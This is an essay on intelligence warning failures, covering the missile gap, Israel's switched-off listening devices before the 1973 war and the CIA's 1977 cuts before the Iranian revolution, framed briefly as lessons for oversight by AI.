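# Technical collection, human judgment and warning failures in intelligence agencies, with lessons for oversight by AI

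## How intelligence agencies collect and judge information

Intelligence agencies gather information that foreign governments and armed groups want to keep hidden, judge what it means, and warn their own leaders of danger. In the United States, 18 organisations share this work. The best known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits spies and writes assessments, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Since about 1960, American agencies have relied increasingly on technical collection, which uses satellites, aircraft, sensors and intercept equipment. Critics, some of them inside government, have argued for almost as long that focusing on technology took money and attention away from the people who recruit spies and interpret the information, and that surprises followed. Organisations that hand assessment or monitoring to artificial intelligence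 (AI) now face a similar choice, which is one reason to re-examine the old cases.

### From a question to a warning

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, an official guide for the public, divides the work into planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. The president, the National Security Council and the main departments decide which questions matter most. Collectors then gather raw intelligence, material that nobody has yet examined properly, such as a reel of film, hours of phone calls in a foreign language or a spy's account of a meeting. During processing, photo interpreters study the images, linguists translate, codebreakers decode, and other staff put the spy's account into a form that someone unfamiliar with the case can follow.

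Analysts then work out what the information means. Some work from one kind of collection, such as photographs. Others do all-source analysis, which draws on every available kind, as ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* explains. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the 18 organisations.) The agencies write a joint judgment, called a National Intelligence Estimate, on the largest questions, and an agency that disagrees can record its dissent in a footnote. Finished reports go to political and military leaders, and some of these reports appear every morning in the President's Daily Brief. The readers' questions and complaints then start the process again.

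A warning needs all of this to work. An analyst has to judge that an attack or upheaval is coming and tell a leader early enough, and the leader has to believe it. A warning failure occurs when an agency misses an event that people expected it to foresee, or foresees the event but no one heeds the warning. The definition is broad because the process can break down at almost any point. Leaders may never ask the question, film may go unexamined, an analyst may misjudge good evidence, or the president may ignore the warning. Reliance on machines could explain some of these breakdowns but has little to do with others.

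### What spies, intercepts and photographs reveal

Human intelligence comes from people, known as human sources. They are mainly agents whom an intelligence officer, called a case officer, has recruited and runs. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, including the data that a missile radios to the ground during a test. Imagery intelligence comes from photographs and other images, mostly taken from satellites and aircraft. The official guide lists other types, including open sources such as newspapers and the internet, but the debate over machines and people has mostly concerned these three.

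Photographs are good for counting and locating large, stationary things, but they work badly against people who own nothing large. The Congressional Research Service (2005) contrasted the Soviet Union's massive military infrastructure, which was easy to see from above, with terrorist cells "often having no perceptible infrastructure". Even when photographs show equipment, they don't show what it is going to be used for. Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at Haifa University, writes in *A Heterodox Conclusion on Intelligence Failures in the Age of Cyberwarfare* (2017) that American satellites could observe every Iraqi tank on the border of Kuwait in August 1990, yet the invasion still surprised Washington.

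Intercepts can reveal a plan only if someone mentions it on a channel the eavesdropper can read. In 1941 Japan's leaders assumed that no code was safe, so they kept the attack on Pearl Harbor out of their diplomatic cables, which the Americans were reading, and their fleet sailed under radio silence. In 1950 a Chinese army of 260,000 men entered Korea with little radio equipment, moving at night along side roads, and escaped detection by both intercept stations and aerial cameras. Bar-Joseph concludes that an opponent usually knows it may be under technical surveillance and can act accordingly.

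A well-placed human source can report what a ruler intends, or what his generals say about him in private. But such sources are rare, and under a strict police state they may be impossible to recruit. They can also lie, exaggerate their access, or work for the other side. Agencies therefore practise source validation, which means checking that sources have the access they claim and are telling the truth. Leaders may also reject accurate reports, as Stalin did in 1941 when his networks repeatedly warned him that Germany would attack in June and he preferred to trust Hitler.

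The usual rule, that machines reveal capabilities and people reveal intentions, is roughly right but has many exceptions. Both kinds of source seem to deserve credit in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. An essay on the website of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, credits photographs from U-2 spy planes with giving President Kennedy the time and evidence he needed. Bar-Joseph credits a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, whose information allowed the Americans to identify the missiles.

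### Cameras overhead and the missile gap

The United States turned to machines in the 1950s largely because it had so few spies in the right places. The U-2, a high-flying reconnaissance aircraft, began crossing the Soviet Union in 1956. Corona, the first photographic satellite programme, succeeded on its fourteenth attempt, in August 1960. That one mission brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by the retired CIA analysts John Bird and Joan Bird. Corona dropped its exposed film to earth in capsules, so interpreters waited days or weeks for the pictures. From the end of 1976, a new type of satellite, the KH-11, sent its images by radio, and interpreters could see a place almost as it was at that moment.

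The great success of these programmes was correcting a belief known as the missile gap. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. By the 1960 presidential election, in which John Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap, the American press was crediting the Soviets with hundreds of operational launchers, as an NSA veteran recalls in *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*.

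The secret estimates were lower, but they rested only on some flight tests and rough guesses at what Soviet factories could produce. Each military service filled the gaps with its own assumptions. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, expected about 200 missiles by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy expected about 50. The CIA's estimate was in between.

Bird and Bird point out that the analysts had to establish that missiles were absent from most of the Soviet Union, a country covering a sixth of the world's land. The U-2 had photographed the two main test centres but not most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. Corona could cover those areas. Interpreters already knew roughly what a launch site looked like from pictures of the test ranges. As they worked through the suspect areas, they found that many held no missiles, or only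 the beginnings of construction.

In September 1961, the revised national estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* put the force at 10 to 25 launchers and said it would not grow much in the coming months. Its drafters thought they had good coverage of a little over half of the most likely deployment areas. The Air Force's intelligence chief had the same pictures but still estimated about 50 launchers. The Soviets had in fact found their first ICBM so unwieldy that they placed it at only one operational site, and later accounts usually put the number of launchers there at four.

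| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs or launchers, mid to late 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1960 | about 200 |
| Army and Navy forecast, 1960 | about 50 |
| National estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 |
| Later accounts of the actual force | about 4 |

Human sources played a larger part in this than the table suggests. Collectors had first learned where to point their equipment from fragments of information supplied by émigrés. In the spring of 1961, Penkovsky correctly reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and that very few missiles were operational. Yet the June estimate stayed at 50 to 100, and officials conceded only later that summer that this was "probably too high", in a memorandum that the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. Penkovsky's report alone was apparently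 not enough to change the estimate much, but once analysts also had the photographs, the number fell by three quarters or more.

The missile gap was also close to an ideal problem for photography. Analysts had to count large, fixed objects, and the count was, unusually, good evidence of whether Khrushchev was lying. They still had to infer what Soviet leaders wanted next. The September estimate judged that Moscow was aiming for several hundred launchers, but no photograph could confirm that.

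### The claim and its rivals

The argument against relying on machines is that as money and status move from people to machines, an agency gets worse at interpreting what it collects, and so fails to give a warning that a better-balanced agency would have given.

In *A Review of the Intelligence Community* (1971), James Schlesinger, a White House budget official who ran the CIA two years later, reported that costs had soared over the previous decade while the quality of the product had not kept up. He gave satellite photography full credit for what it had taught Washington about the military capabilities of possible enemies, but thought the rest of the new collection had done nothing comparable for knowledge of foreign "intentions, doctrines, and political processes". Agencies saw bigger collection programmes as their route to survival, so they answered criticism of their assessments by asking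 for more data, while analysts were "swamped". According to the CIA's retrospective, *A Look Back … The Landmark Schlesinger Report, 1971*, collectors had become more influential in their agencies than analysts, and collection guided analysis when it should have been the other way round.

Other official sources at least agree that technology received a lot of money. The Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the agencies in the mid-1970s, called technology's impact on intelligence production the CIA's most significant development of the 1960s and remarked on the large budgets involved. About thirty years after the CIA's founding, the Defense Department managed some 80 percent of the national intelligence budget, including the major technical programmes, according to a government paper published by the Office of the Historian. That figure covers much besides satellites, and it cannot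 show that spending on technology took resources from spies or analysts. For direct evidence that it did, critics usually cite the CIA's 1977 job cuts or the agencies' shortage of people to read satellite images in the 1990s.

Schlesinger provides weaker evidence that interpretation declined. He did list possibilities that the agencies had been inclined to overlook, such as Soviet willingness to invade Czechoslovakia in 1968. But he offered no comparison with the years before satellites, and he put most of the blame on fragmented management. His evidence is consistent with analysts remaining as skilled as before while the amount of material they had to interpret grew. More than thirty years later, Kevin O'Connell's *The Role of Science and Technology in Transforming American Intelligence* similarly described a severe imbalance between the technology used to collect data and the technology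 used to make sense of it. An agency with that imbalance may miss things even if its analysts' skills haven't declined.

Other explanations for failure don't involve technology. Analysts or leaders may hold a fixed belief about an enemy and fit each new report to it, whether the report comes from a spy or a satellite. A country may rank so low among the government's priorities that hardly anyone is watching it. General budget cuts may weaken all of an agency's work at once. In his foreword to Jeffrey Cooper's *Curing Analytic Pathologies* (2005), Fritz Ermarth, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, blamed many of the failings after the Cold War on cuts in money and staff while priorities were multiplying.

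Deception is harder to separate from reliance on machines as an explanation for warning failures. An enemy can feed lies to a case officer as well as hide from a camera, and Khrushchev fooled the Americans with speeches alone. But satellite orbits are predictable, as O'Connell notes, and if an agency depends on one kind of collection, an enemy has to defeat only that kind. In such a case, deception and reliance on machines would both have contributed to the failure. The remaining alternative explanation is that policymakers received a sound warning and did nothing. Where that happened, more spies and better analysts would probably have changed little.

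### Betts's argument

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, built a general theory on that last possibility. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978), he argued that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous, judgment about it is ambivalent, and the reforms adopted after each disaster weaken over time. He attributed the worst failures mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, and less to analysts who miss relevant data.

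He also thought that most remedies create new problems while they solve old ones, and two cases in his notes illustrate this. Before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. Before the Middle East war of October 1973, officials disregarded raw signs of an attack because finished analysis had played down the chance of war. A rule to give analysis more weight than raw reports would have helped in the first case and done harm in the second.

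If Betts is right, the last step in the claim about machines is the weakest, since leaders might have ignored better interpretation anyway. But even if some failures are inevitable, better interpretation could still make them less frequent. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, James Wirtz (2024) also draws from Betts the proposition that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a significant failure. This weakens the idea that agencies fail simply because they lack a spy, but they may still miss the signals because they have too few people to read them.

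### Failures get inquiries and successes stay secret

Betts repeats a story about an official who worked in the British Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues came to him predicting war. "I denied it each time," he reportedly said. "I was only wrong twice." His forecasts were almost always right, but he missed both world wars.

A correct forecast of an attack can look false, because the enemy may call off the attack once surprise is gone. Cynthia Grabo adds in *Warning Intelligence* that a non-event attracts no attention and that secrecy hides many of the details. Thwarted attacks are far more numerous than successful ones but draw less notice, according to the summary of an interview with Betts on War Room, the U.S. Army War College's online journal. Even insiders lack a fair sample of cases. Ermarth wrote in 2005 that an adequate body of case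 studies covering both successes and failures "simply does not now exist".

The claim about machines concerns the chance that an agency fails when it relies heavily on them, P(failure | reliance). A collection of famous disasters shows only the share of failures in which the agency relied heavily on machines, P(reliance | failure). Suppose an agency uses satellites on 95 of every 100 problems it watches and fails on one problem in ten, whether or not it uses them. Satellites will then be involved in 95 percent of its failures without having caused any of them. Bar-Joseph's list has this weakness because it compares a series of American surprises from 1941 to 2001 with a few cases in which spies gave good warning, and leaves out successes of technical collection such as the missile gap. He also opens by saying that warning failures come from misreading information already in hand, which is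 hard to reconcile with his remedy of more spies.

An individual case can still support the claim if budget papers show that an agency cut case officers or analysts to pay for technical systems, and if it later missed the kind of information those people had been supplying. The case is stronger if someone predicted the failure beforehand, because after a disaster people can easily find the cause they already suspected. Comparisons are better still, either of the same target before and after a cut or of two agencies watching the same country, one with good human sources and one without. A case counts against the claim if a leader ignored a clear warning, or if the human sources were as wrong as the technical ones.

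The strongest evidence would be a case in which someone received a warning from a human source and set it aside because technical collection showed nothing. Relying on technical collection does active harm in that situation, because people take the lack of a signal as proof that all is well. The people involved sometimes leave minutes or testimony that record why they felt safe.

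## Israel in 1973: listening devices that leaders believed were switched on

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish fast day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria jointly attacked Israel while most of its army was still at home. Israel depended unusually heavily on warning. That morning David Elazar, chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), told ministers that reservists made up three quarters of his forces and that a full call-up took 24 hours, according to minutes translated in *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), from the Center for Israel Education (CIE). Israeli leaders had counted on at least 48 hours' notice, largely because of listening devices hidden in Egypt, which the few people who knew of them called the country's "insurance policy". The men relying on the devices thought they were on, but they were off for most of the week before the attack.

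### What the devices could hear

Much about the "special means of collection", as Israeli officials called them, is still secret. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* quotes the American journalist Howard Blum's description of battery-powered devices attached to telephone and cable connections buried in the sand outside Cairo. A radio signal from Israel switched them on, and operators could then hear calls and any conversation in the rooms with the telephones and telex machines. Uri Naaman, then an intelligence lieutenant who knew the material well, said there was "no gold there", but that it let Israel get past Egyptian disinformation.

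In the summer of 1972 the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, Yoel Ben Porat, promised Prime Minister Golda Meir that these devices would allow a timely warning. (The Hamas attack of October 2023 surprised the same unit, now called 8200.) The devices seemed to succeed in May 1973, when Egypt massed its forces, the devices indicated an exercise, and no attack came. But *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a Times of Israel article, reports that President Anwar Sadat had meant to attack that month and postponed only because Syria wanted time to absorb new Soviet weapons. If so, the episode was poor evidence that the devices could distinguish an exercise from a real plan.

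That summer the Egyptians found some Israeli equipment. Israel Hayom reports that it had no direct link to the listening devices, while The Wilson Quarterly's *Why did Israel fail to anticipate the Yom Kippur War?* (2014), summarising research by Uri Bar-Joseph, says it was one of them. The discovery made Israeli officers fear losing the devices still in place. Replacing even a battery meant sending commandos into Egypt. From June the devices ran only for a few hours of maintenance tests every few weeks.

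Only the head of Military Intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, could order the listening devices switched on. His directorate was also the only Israeli body responsible for interpreting all the collected information. He therefore judged how likely war was and also controlled the best instrument for checking that judgment.

### Six days in October

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly to tell Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack, and foreign intelligence sources had already supplied 11 warnings that month.

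On Monday 1 October, Egypt began a large exercise along the Suez Canal that concealed its preparations for an attack. Ashraf Marwan warned of war the same day, Ginsburg reports in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. Marwan was an adviser to Sadat, a son-in-law of the previous president, and the most valuable human source for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Zeira had seen Egypt hold large exercises in 1971, 1972 and May 1973, and he thought this was another one.

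His head of collection, Colonel Menachem Digli, was less comfortable and asked Zeira two or three times a day, from Sunday to Thursday, to activate the devices. Digli later testified that he had not expected war either, but Syria's deployment was its largest since 1967 and he thought the situation called for every available means. Zeira refused on 2 October and again when Digli learned that camouflage nets were coming off the tanks. At about this time Elazar, uneasy about the build-up, asked Zeira whether the devices were working. Zeira led him to believe they were, according to Bar-Joseph's account in the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*.

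On 3 October Meir consulted her advisers and accepted the view of her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, that Egypt would prefer another round of diplomacy to a war. The next night Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet advisers from Egypt and Syria. Zeira called this the most "problematic and serious" sign so far, but still did not expect an attack. He did allow the devices to be run that night. Colonel Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated them, says this was only a technical check, which Zeira wanted finished by six in the morning.

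On Friday 5 October, at an emergency meeting in his office, Dayan asked Zeira whether there was anything unusual in the chatter on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," Zeira replied. According to Langotsky, the devices had been off for at least three hours by then. *From low probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014) reports that the IDF put its regular forces on the highest alert but did not call up reserves. Transcripts quoted by Gross in *'Odds of war lower than low'* show that Zeira told the General Staff the odds of a coordinated attack were "lower than low".

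At 4:45 that afternoon his directorate received a message that the Syrians had said they were expelling the Soviet experts because they and Egypt intended to go to war. This should have ended the argument, but the directorate did not circulate the warning until 6:35 the next morning. According to Gross in *Declassified*, an officer recalled that Zeira had ordered the message held, but Zeira said he did not remember giving the order. Digli finally got permission to activate the devices that Friday night, and he dated their first real use to about midnight, 14 hours before the war.

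By then Marwan had summoned the head of the Mossad, Zvi Zamir, to London. A telephone call woke Meir at 03:50 on Saturday with the result of their meeting. According to the full report, translated in the Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, the chance of an attack that day was 99 percent, and the attack would come towards evening. The report described the bridges the Egyptians would build and their plan to advance about ten kilometres beyond the canal.

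At 08:05 Elazar asked for 200,000 reservists, who would be ready around noon on Sunday. Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000. Meir sided with Elazar, but the attack began at about two that afternoon, hours earlier than Marwan had said. On the Golan Heights, 177 Israeli tanks faced about 1,400 Syrian ones. Israel recovered and ended the war with the upper hand, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died.

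### Why silence counted as evidence

After the war Elazar told Ben Porat that Zeira's assurances had confused him because he knew what the devices could do. He had reasoned that if they gave no sign of war, "that means that everything is okay". Dayan told the inquiry he had believed Egypt could not prepare a war without Israel knowing, largely because he thought the devices were on, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*. Israel Galili, a minister close to Meir, had also been certain they were on. When a member of the inquiry told him they were not, he said he was "shocked, not surprised".

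These men had plenty of other evidence, including aerial photographs of the Egyptian build-up and the Soviet evacuation. They weighed it against the lack of warning from the listening devices, which they trusted more. That would have been reasonable if the devices had been switched on, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a minister looks at the troops on the border and puts the chance of war within days at 30 percent. A working device would pick up signs of a real attack 80 percent of the time, and would give a false alarm during 10 percent of exercises. Silence then has a probability of 0.2 if war is coming and 0.9 if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

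P(war | silence) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.09

So the minister can worry much less. But if the device is off, silence is certain whether or not war is coming, so the probabilities of silence, 0.2 and 0.9, both become 1, and the chance of war stays at 30 percent.

| State of the device | Chance of silence if war is coming | Chance of silence if not | Chance of war after silence |
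|---|---|---|---|
| On, detects 80% of attacks | 0.20 | 0.90 | 9% |
| On, but the enemy avoids the telephone, so it detects 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 28% |
| Equally likely to be on (detecting 80%) or off | 0.60 | 0.95 | 21% |
| Off | 1 | 1 | 30% |

If the Soviet evacuation was three times as likely before a war as during an exercise, it alone would raise the probability of war from 30 percent to 56 percent, which is surely enough to call up reservists. A minister who also counted the silence of a device he wrongly believed was on would arrive at 22 percent.

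Silence from a monitor is reassuring only if the monitor is running and would probably detect the thing people fear. Elazar tried to check that the devices were running, but he asked Zeira, who had kept them off. Digli and Ben Porat knew they were off, but both worked under Zeira. Digli said he had not gone so far as to lie down across his commander's door. A daily note from the operators to the chief of staff, listing which devices had been on and for how long, would have corrected the mistake even if nobody had intercepted anything about war.

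### Did Zeira mislead his superiors?

Bar-Joseph thinks Zeira deliberately misled his superiors about whether the devices were on. In *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) he calls this confusion the "missing link" between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to mobilise. Zeira told the inquiry that he had answered Dayan's question about chatter without referring to the devices, and that he had a duty to report only to the chief of staff. That duty does not justify his conduct towards Elazar, who was the chief of staff. Asked why he hadn't consulted Elazar, Zeira said he did not usually pass the buck upwards. Bar-Joseph concedes that Zeira's motive may never be fully explained.

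Forty years later Zeira told Israel Hayom that he had a document from the operator showing that the devices ran from Thursday night until 11 on Friday morning and picked up nothing significant. The historian Yigal Kipnis, who says he has seen classified material about this, agrees that the devices were switched on for more than a technical check. If they are right, "totally quiet" may have been an honest description of that one night, but it would not justify what Elazar believed about the days before.

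Drawing on published evidence and open archives, Adam Raz agrees with Bar-Joseph in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice* that the devices were off and that Zeira misled people about it, but he doubts that Dayan was among the deceived. Raz argues that Dayan wanted Egypt and Syria to strike first and the regular army to hold a new defensive line, a policy that did not require knowing the hour of the attack. In his view, Zeira was serving Dayan's policy, and the information was kept from Meir and Elazar, who opposed the policy.

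Dayan's arguments on 6 October for a smaller call-up and against a pre-emptive strike fit this theory, but they also fit a simpler one, that he feared looking like the aggressor to the Americans. His testimony that he had thought the devices were on counts against Raz, though a minister under investigation had good reason to say so. Bar-Joseph's version requires fewer hidden motives and seems more likely. Even if Raz is right about Dayan, Elazar and Galili were still reassured by the lack of warnings from devices that were switched off.

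### The belief that Egypt would not attack

The older, official explanation is that Military Intelligence clung to a fixed belief, which Israelis call "the conception". The belief was that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft able to cripple the Israeli air force and missiles to deter strikes deep inside Egypt, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Sadat had meanwhile settled for a limited war to force negotiations. Raz rejects the conception as an explanation of Zeira's conduct, but Zeira's testimony makes it hard to dismiss. He said his criterion for activating the devices was uncertainty, and that between 1 and 4 October he had "no doubt" he was looking at an exercise. Yet he also called these sources his insurance in case his analysts were wrong. His confidence in the belief kept him from using the one means he had set aside to test it.

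The fixed belief therefore explains Zeira's estimate better than the silent devices do, since he knew how little they had been used. The devices do more to explain why his superiors accepted it. It is less clear whether activating the devices earlier would have changed anything. Noam Shapira, who was responsible for collecting signals intelligence on the Egyptian front, thinks they would have added nothing to the ample warnings Israel already had. Kipnis says the Egyptians knew Israel was listening and sent the final order to attack in paper envelopes. Naaman, however, remembers that the devices confirmed preparations for a real war once they were fully on.

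Kipnis (2023), in *The October 1973 War*, puts less weight on intelligence. He argues that Meir had promised the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that Israel would not strike first, and that this promise also ruled out a general mobilisation. The promise helps explain why Israel did not bomb the Syrian air force that morning. It explains the missing reservists less well, because Meir approved Elazar's large call-up within hours of Marwan's warning. If she had received an earlier warning and believed it, she would probably have approved the call-up sooner.

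Zamir later faulted Military Intelligence for relying too much on technical sources, according to Defense News' *40 Years Later, Conflicted Accounts of Yom Kippur War*. But the case is poor evidence that machines had displaced spies, because Israel had an agent, Marwan, close to Sadat. His last report turned "low probability" into near certainty, which the photographs and intercepts had not done. Zeira had discounted Marwan partly because Marwan had predicted wars that never came. Zeira later claimed that Marwan was a double agent, which most intelligence officers reject. The case is much better evidence that trust in a technical system can lead people to discount warnings from every other kind of source.

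### What the Agranat Commission changed

The government appointed a commission of inquiry on 21 November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. Its partial report of April 1974 blamed the fixed belief and recommended removing Elazar, Zeira and Zeira's head of research. It found no fault with Dayan, reasoning that he did not have to order precautions beyond those the General Staff proposed. Elazar resigned, protesting that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different criteria, as the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* recounts. Public anger at the commission's leniency towards politicians helped bring down Meir's government.

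Most of the lasting reforms targeted Military Intelligence's monopoly on assessment. Commissioner Yigael Yadin wanted the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry to have their own research staffs so that leaders would hear second opinions, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*. The prime minister gained an intelligence adviser, and Military Intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own accepted assumptions. These were sensible remedies for a fixed belief, but they would have helped less with Elazar's other problem, because a second analyst who also thought the devices were on would have been equally reassured by their silence.

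## The CIA job cuts of 1977 and the Iranian revolution

Israel's intelligence chief discounted an excellent spy in 1973, whereas the United States is usually said to have got rid of its spies later in that decade. On 31 October 1977 the CIA began telling officers in its Directorate of Operations, the branch that recruits and runs human sources, that they would lose their jobs. Less than fifteen months later, a revolution that the agency had not foreseen drove the Shah of Iran, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, an American ally, out of his country. Critics soon linked the cuts to the agency's failure to foresee it. Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, finds considerable truth in the charge but thinks the full explanation is more complicated.

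### Who left and how the CIA chose them

Admiral Stansfield Turner, who took over the CIA in March 1977, ordered the directorate to cut 820 positions over two years. Press reports differed on the directorate's size. Time's *Spooked Spooks at the CIA* put it at 4,500 people, which would make the cut 18 percent. *CIA Begins a Purge of 'Spy' Division* put it at 4,000 officers and 4,000 support staff, which would make the cut 10 percent.

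The CIA cut most of the jobs by not replacing people who retired or resigned. Naval Intelligence Professionals' obituary *Taps ADM Stansfield Turner, USN Ret* (2018) attributes 649 of the 820 cuts to this attrition, 154 to involuntary retirement and 17 to dismissal. The Los Angeles Times (1993) cites almost the same figures from Turner's 1985 memoir.

William Wells, the head of the directorate, explained to his staff in *FY 78 and FY 79 Reductions* (1977) how he would choose whom to cut. Boards of senior officers already ranked everyone in each grade every year, and his staff converted the rankings into points. An officer in the bottom 5 percent in 1977 received 30 points, a rating of "substandard" added 20, and a promotion in the past two years subtracted 20. Those with the most points would be the first to go, although Wells could keep someone doing a unique job until a replacement was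 trained. The points did not reflect language skills or knowledge of particular countries, and Time found speakers of Arabic, Hindustani and Japanese among the people dismissed.

According to Time's *Shaping Tomorrow's CIA*, 212 people received the first notices, which were photocopied memos, on the same day. Officers called the dismissals the "Halloween massacre". The newspaper column *Halloween Massacre* reported a warning from one of those dismissed that another round of cuts could bring down spy networks in Europe and the Middle East.

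The directorate had been shrinking for years by then. James Schlesinger, who had criticized expensive collection in a 1971 review, became CIA director in 1973 and began removing people at once. Time's *The Big Shake-Up in a Gentlemen's Club* reported 600 departures from an agency of 18,000, with 400 more expected that year. By Time's later count, about 750 of Schlesinger's cuts were in Operations. His successors left Turner a plan to remove another 1,400 people over five years, but Turner chose to make a smaller cut more quickly.

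### Did Turner replace spies with machines?

The common account is that Turner cut the jobs to shift the CIA towards technical collection. Naval Intelligence Professionals describe a reorganisation that moved the emphasis from human intelligence to signals intelligence, and in 1977 reporters were already giving "economy" and technology as the reasons for the cuts. The first KH-11 satellite had gone into service only months before Turner arrived, which probably made this account easier to believe.

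That December, Turner (1977) gave senators a different explanation in *Statement by Admiral Stansfield Turner, Director of Central Intelligence, Concerning Personnel Reductions*. He wrote that almost everyone in the agency thought Operations had too many people and therefore managed them too closely and underused their talents. He promised "no meaningful reduction in overseas strength or activities" and little change in the number of operational officers. New technical means could extend collection, he wrote, but they "do not supersede human collectors", because only people could learn about motives, intentions and plans. In a letter to a retired officer, he also wrote that overseas staffing would grow and called himself "bullish" on the agency.

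He was defending himself to the committee that controlled his budget, so the statement is better evidence of what he wanted senators to believe than of what happened abroad. The CIA blacked out the staff numbers before releasing it, so readers cannot use it to check the promise about overseas strength. He also admitted that earlier cuts had already removed most of the marginal performers, so this one meant losing "very competent people".

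Still, there is little evidence that Turner was replacing case officers with satellites. Three directors before him had also thought Operations was too big, and the end of the Vietnam War is a simpler explanation for that than new technology. He defended the speed of the cuts to the senators on management grounds, saying that spreading them over six years would have hurt morale more.

In 1993 Stansfield Turner was still playing down the damage, telling the Los Angeles Times that he had fired only 17 people. In *Burn Before Reading*, his 2005 book about presidents and CIA directors, he wrote that he probably should not have made the cuts at all, though this does not mean he blamed them for the failure in Iran.

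### "Not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation"

The unrest became serious in January 1978, when an Iranian newspaper attacked Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, an exiled cleric who had opposed the Shah for fifteen years. Religious students rioted in Qom, and protests spread. The Shah imposed martial law in September, appointed a military government in early November, and left Iran on 16 January 1979. Khomeini's supporters took power the next month.

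In August 1978 the CIA issued *Iran After the Shah*, a paper on whether power would pass smoothly to a successor under certain assumptions. Its preface contains the most quoted sentence of the affair: "Iran is not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation." The paper had been finished in early summer, and apparently nobody asked whether it still made sense to publish it in late August. But the sentence reflected what most officials thought. In September the Defense Intelligence Agency expected the Shah to remain in power for another ten years, according to Lim's *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*.

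By early November the CIA's analysts had concluded that the Shah might fall. On 11 November President Carter sent his senior advisers a sharp note about the quality of the intelligence he was getting. Robert Bowie, who ran the CIA's analytical branch, then called the National Foreign Assessment Center, wanted to know how his people could have been so wrong. He asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had written about misperception between governments, and John Devlin, an insider, to find out. The two men disclosed that Devlin bore some responsibility for one of the papers under review.

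### What Jervis and Devlin found

Devlin and Jervis's (1979) post-mortem, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis Mid-1977 – 7 November 1978*, is less critical of the analysts than its reputation suggests. Devlin and Jervis thought the revolution had no real precedent, since huge unarmed crowds kept returning to the streets even though a loyal army was shooting at them. They did not think the analysts, given what they knew and believed, could have recognised the danger much before September 1978, but they thought better methods would have improved the chances of seeing it before November.

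One problem was that Iran's domestic politics had been a low priority for years. Officials thought the country was stable, so they collected little information about its politics, which left them with no reason to doubt its stability.

Their information came from the top of society. No American official asked any rank-and-file protester about his grievances or which leaders he respected. Neither the embassy nor the CIA station in Tehran reported how large the demonstrations were or who was in them. Khomeini's recorded sermons were circulating on cassettes, but the analysts had a transcript of only one. The embassy took two and a half weeks to link the Qom riots to the newspaper attack, which the Washington Post had reported within days. Devlin and Jervis concluded that millions of Iranians had hated the Shah, but they found the word "hate" in official documents only once, in a report about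 one ayatollah's feelings towards another.

The American consulates in provincial cities were generally more pessimistic than the embassy. Devlin and Jervis suggest this was because consular staff dealt every day with people outside the elite, though they note that some of those cities may have been more rebellious than Tehran.

The CIA's senior political analyst for Iran knew the language and culture, had written about the clergy's political influence, and had repeatedly asked for more information on religion, but he still expected the Shah to survive. A lack of expertise in Washington therefore explains little of the failure to foresee the revolution. The analyst had few colleagues to argue with, and they tended to defer to him. Lim puts the number of full-time Iran analysts at four. The State Department's Iran desk officer was probably the most pessimistic official in the government, but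 the CIA's political analysts rarely spoke to him.

The analysts also spent too much of their time writing short news items. They got most credit for appearing in the National Intelligence Daily, a secret newspaper for senior officials that mainly ran such items. In September 1978, one of its longer articles, on the Shah's prospects, covered his mood, the army's loyalty and the opposition in paragraphs of two or three sentences each. Several items that month implied that he would fail to win over the moderate clergy, but readers saw them one at a time and had to draw the conclusion themselves. Between the summer of 1977 and November 1978, nobody at the centre wrote a paper mainly about whether the regime could fall.

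### Waiting for the crackdown

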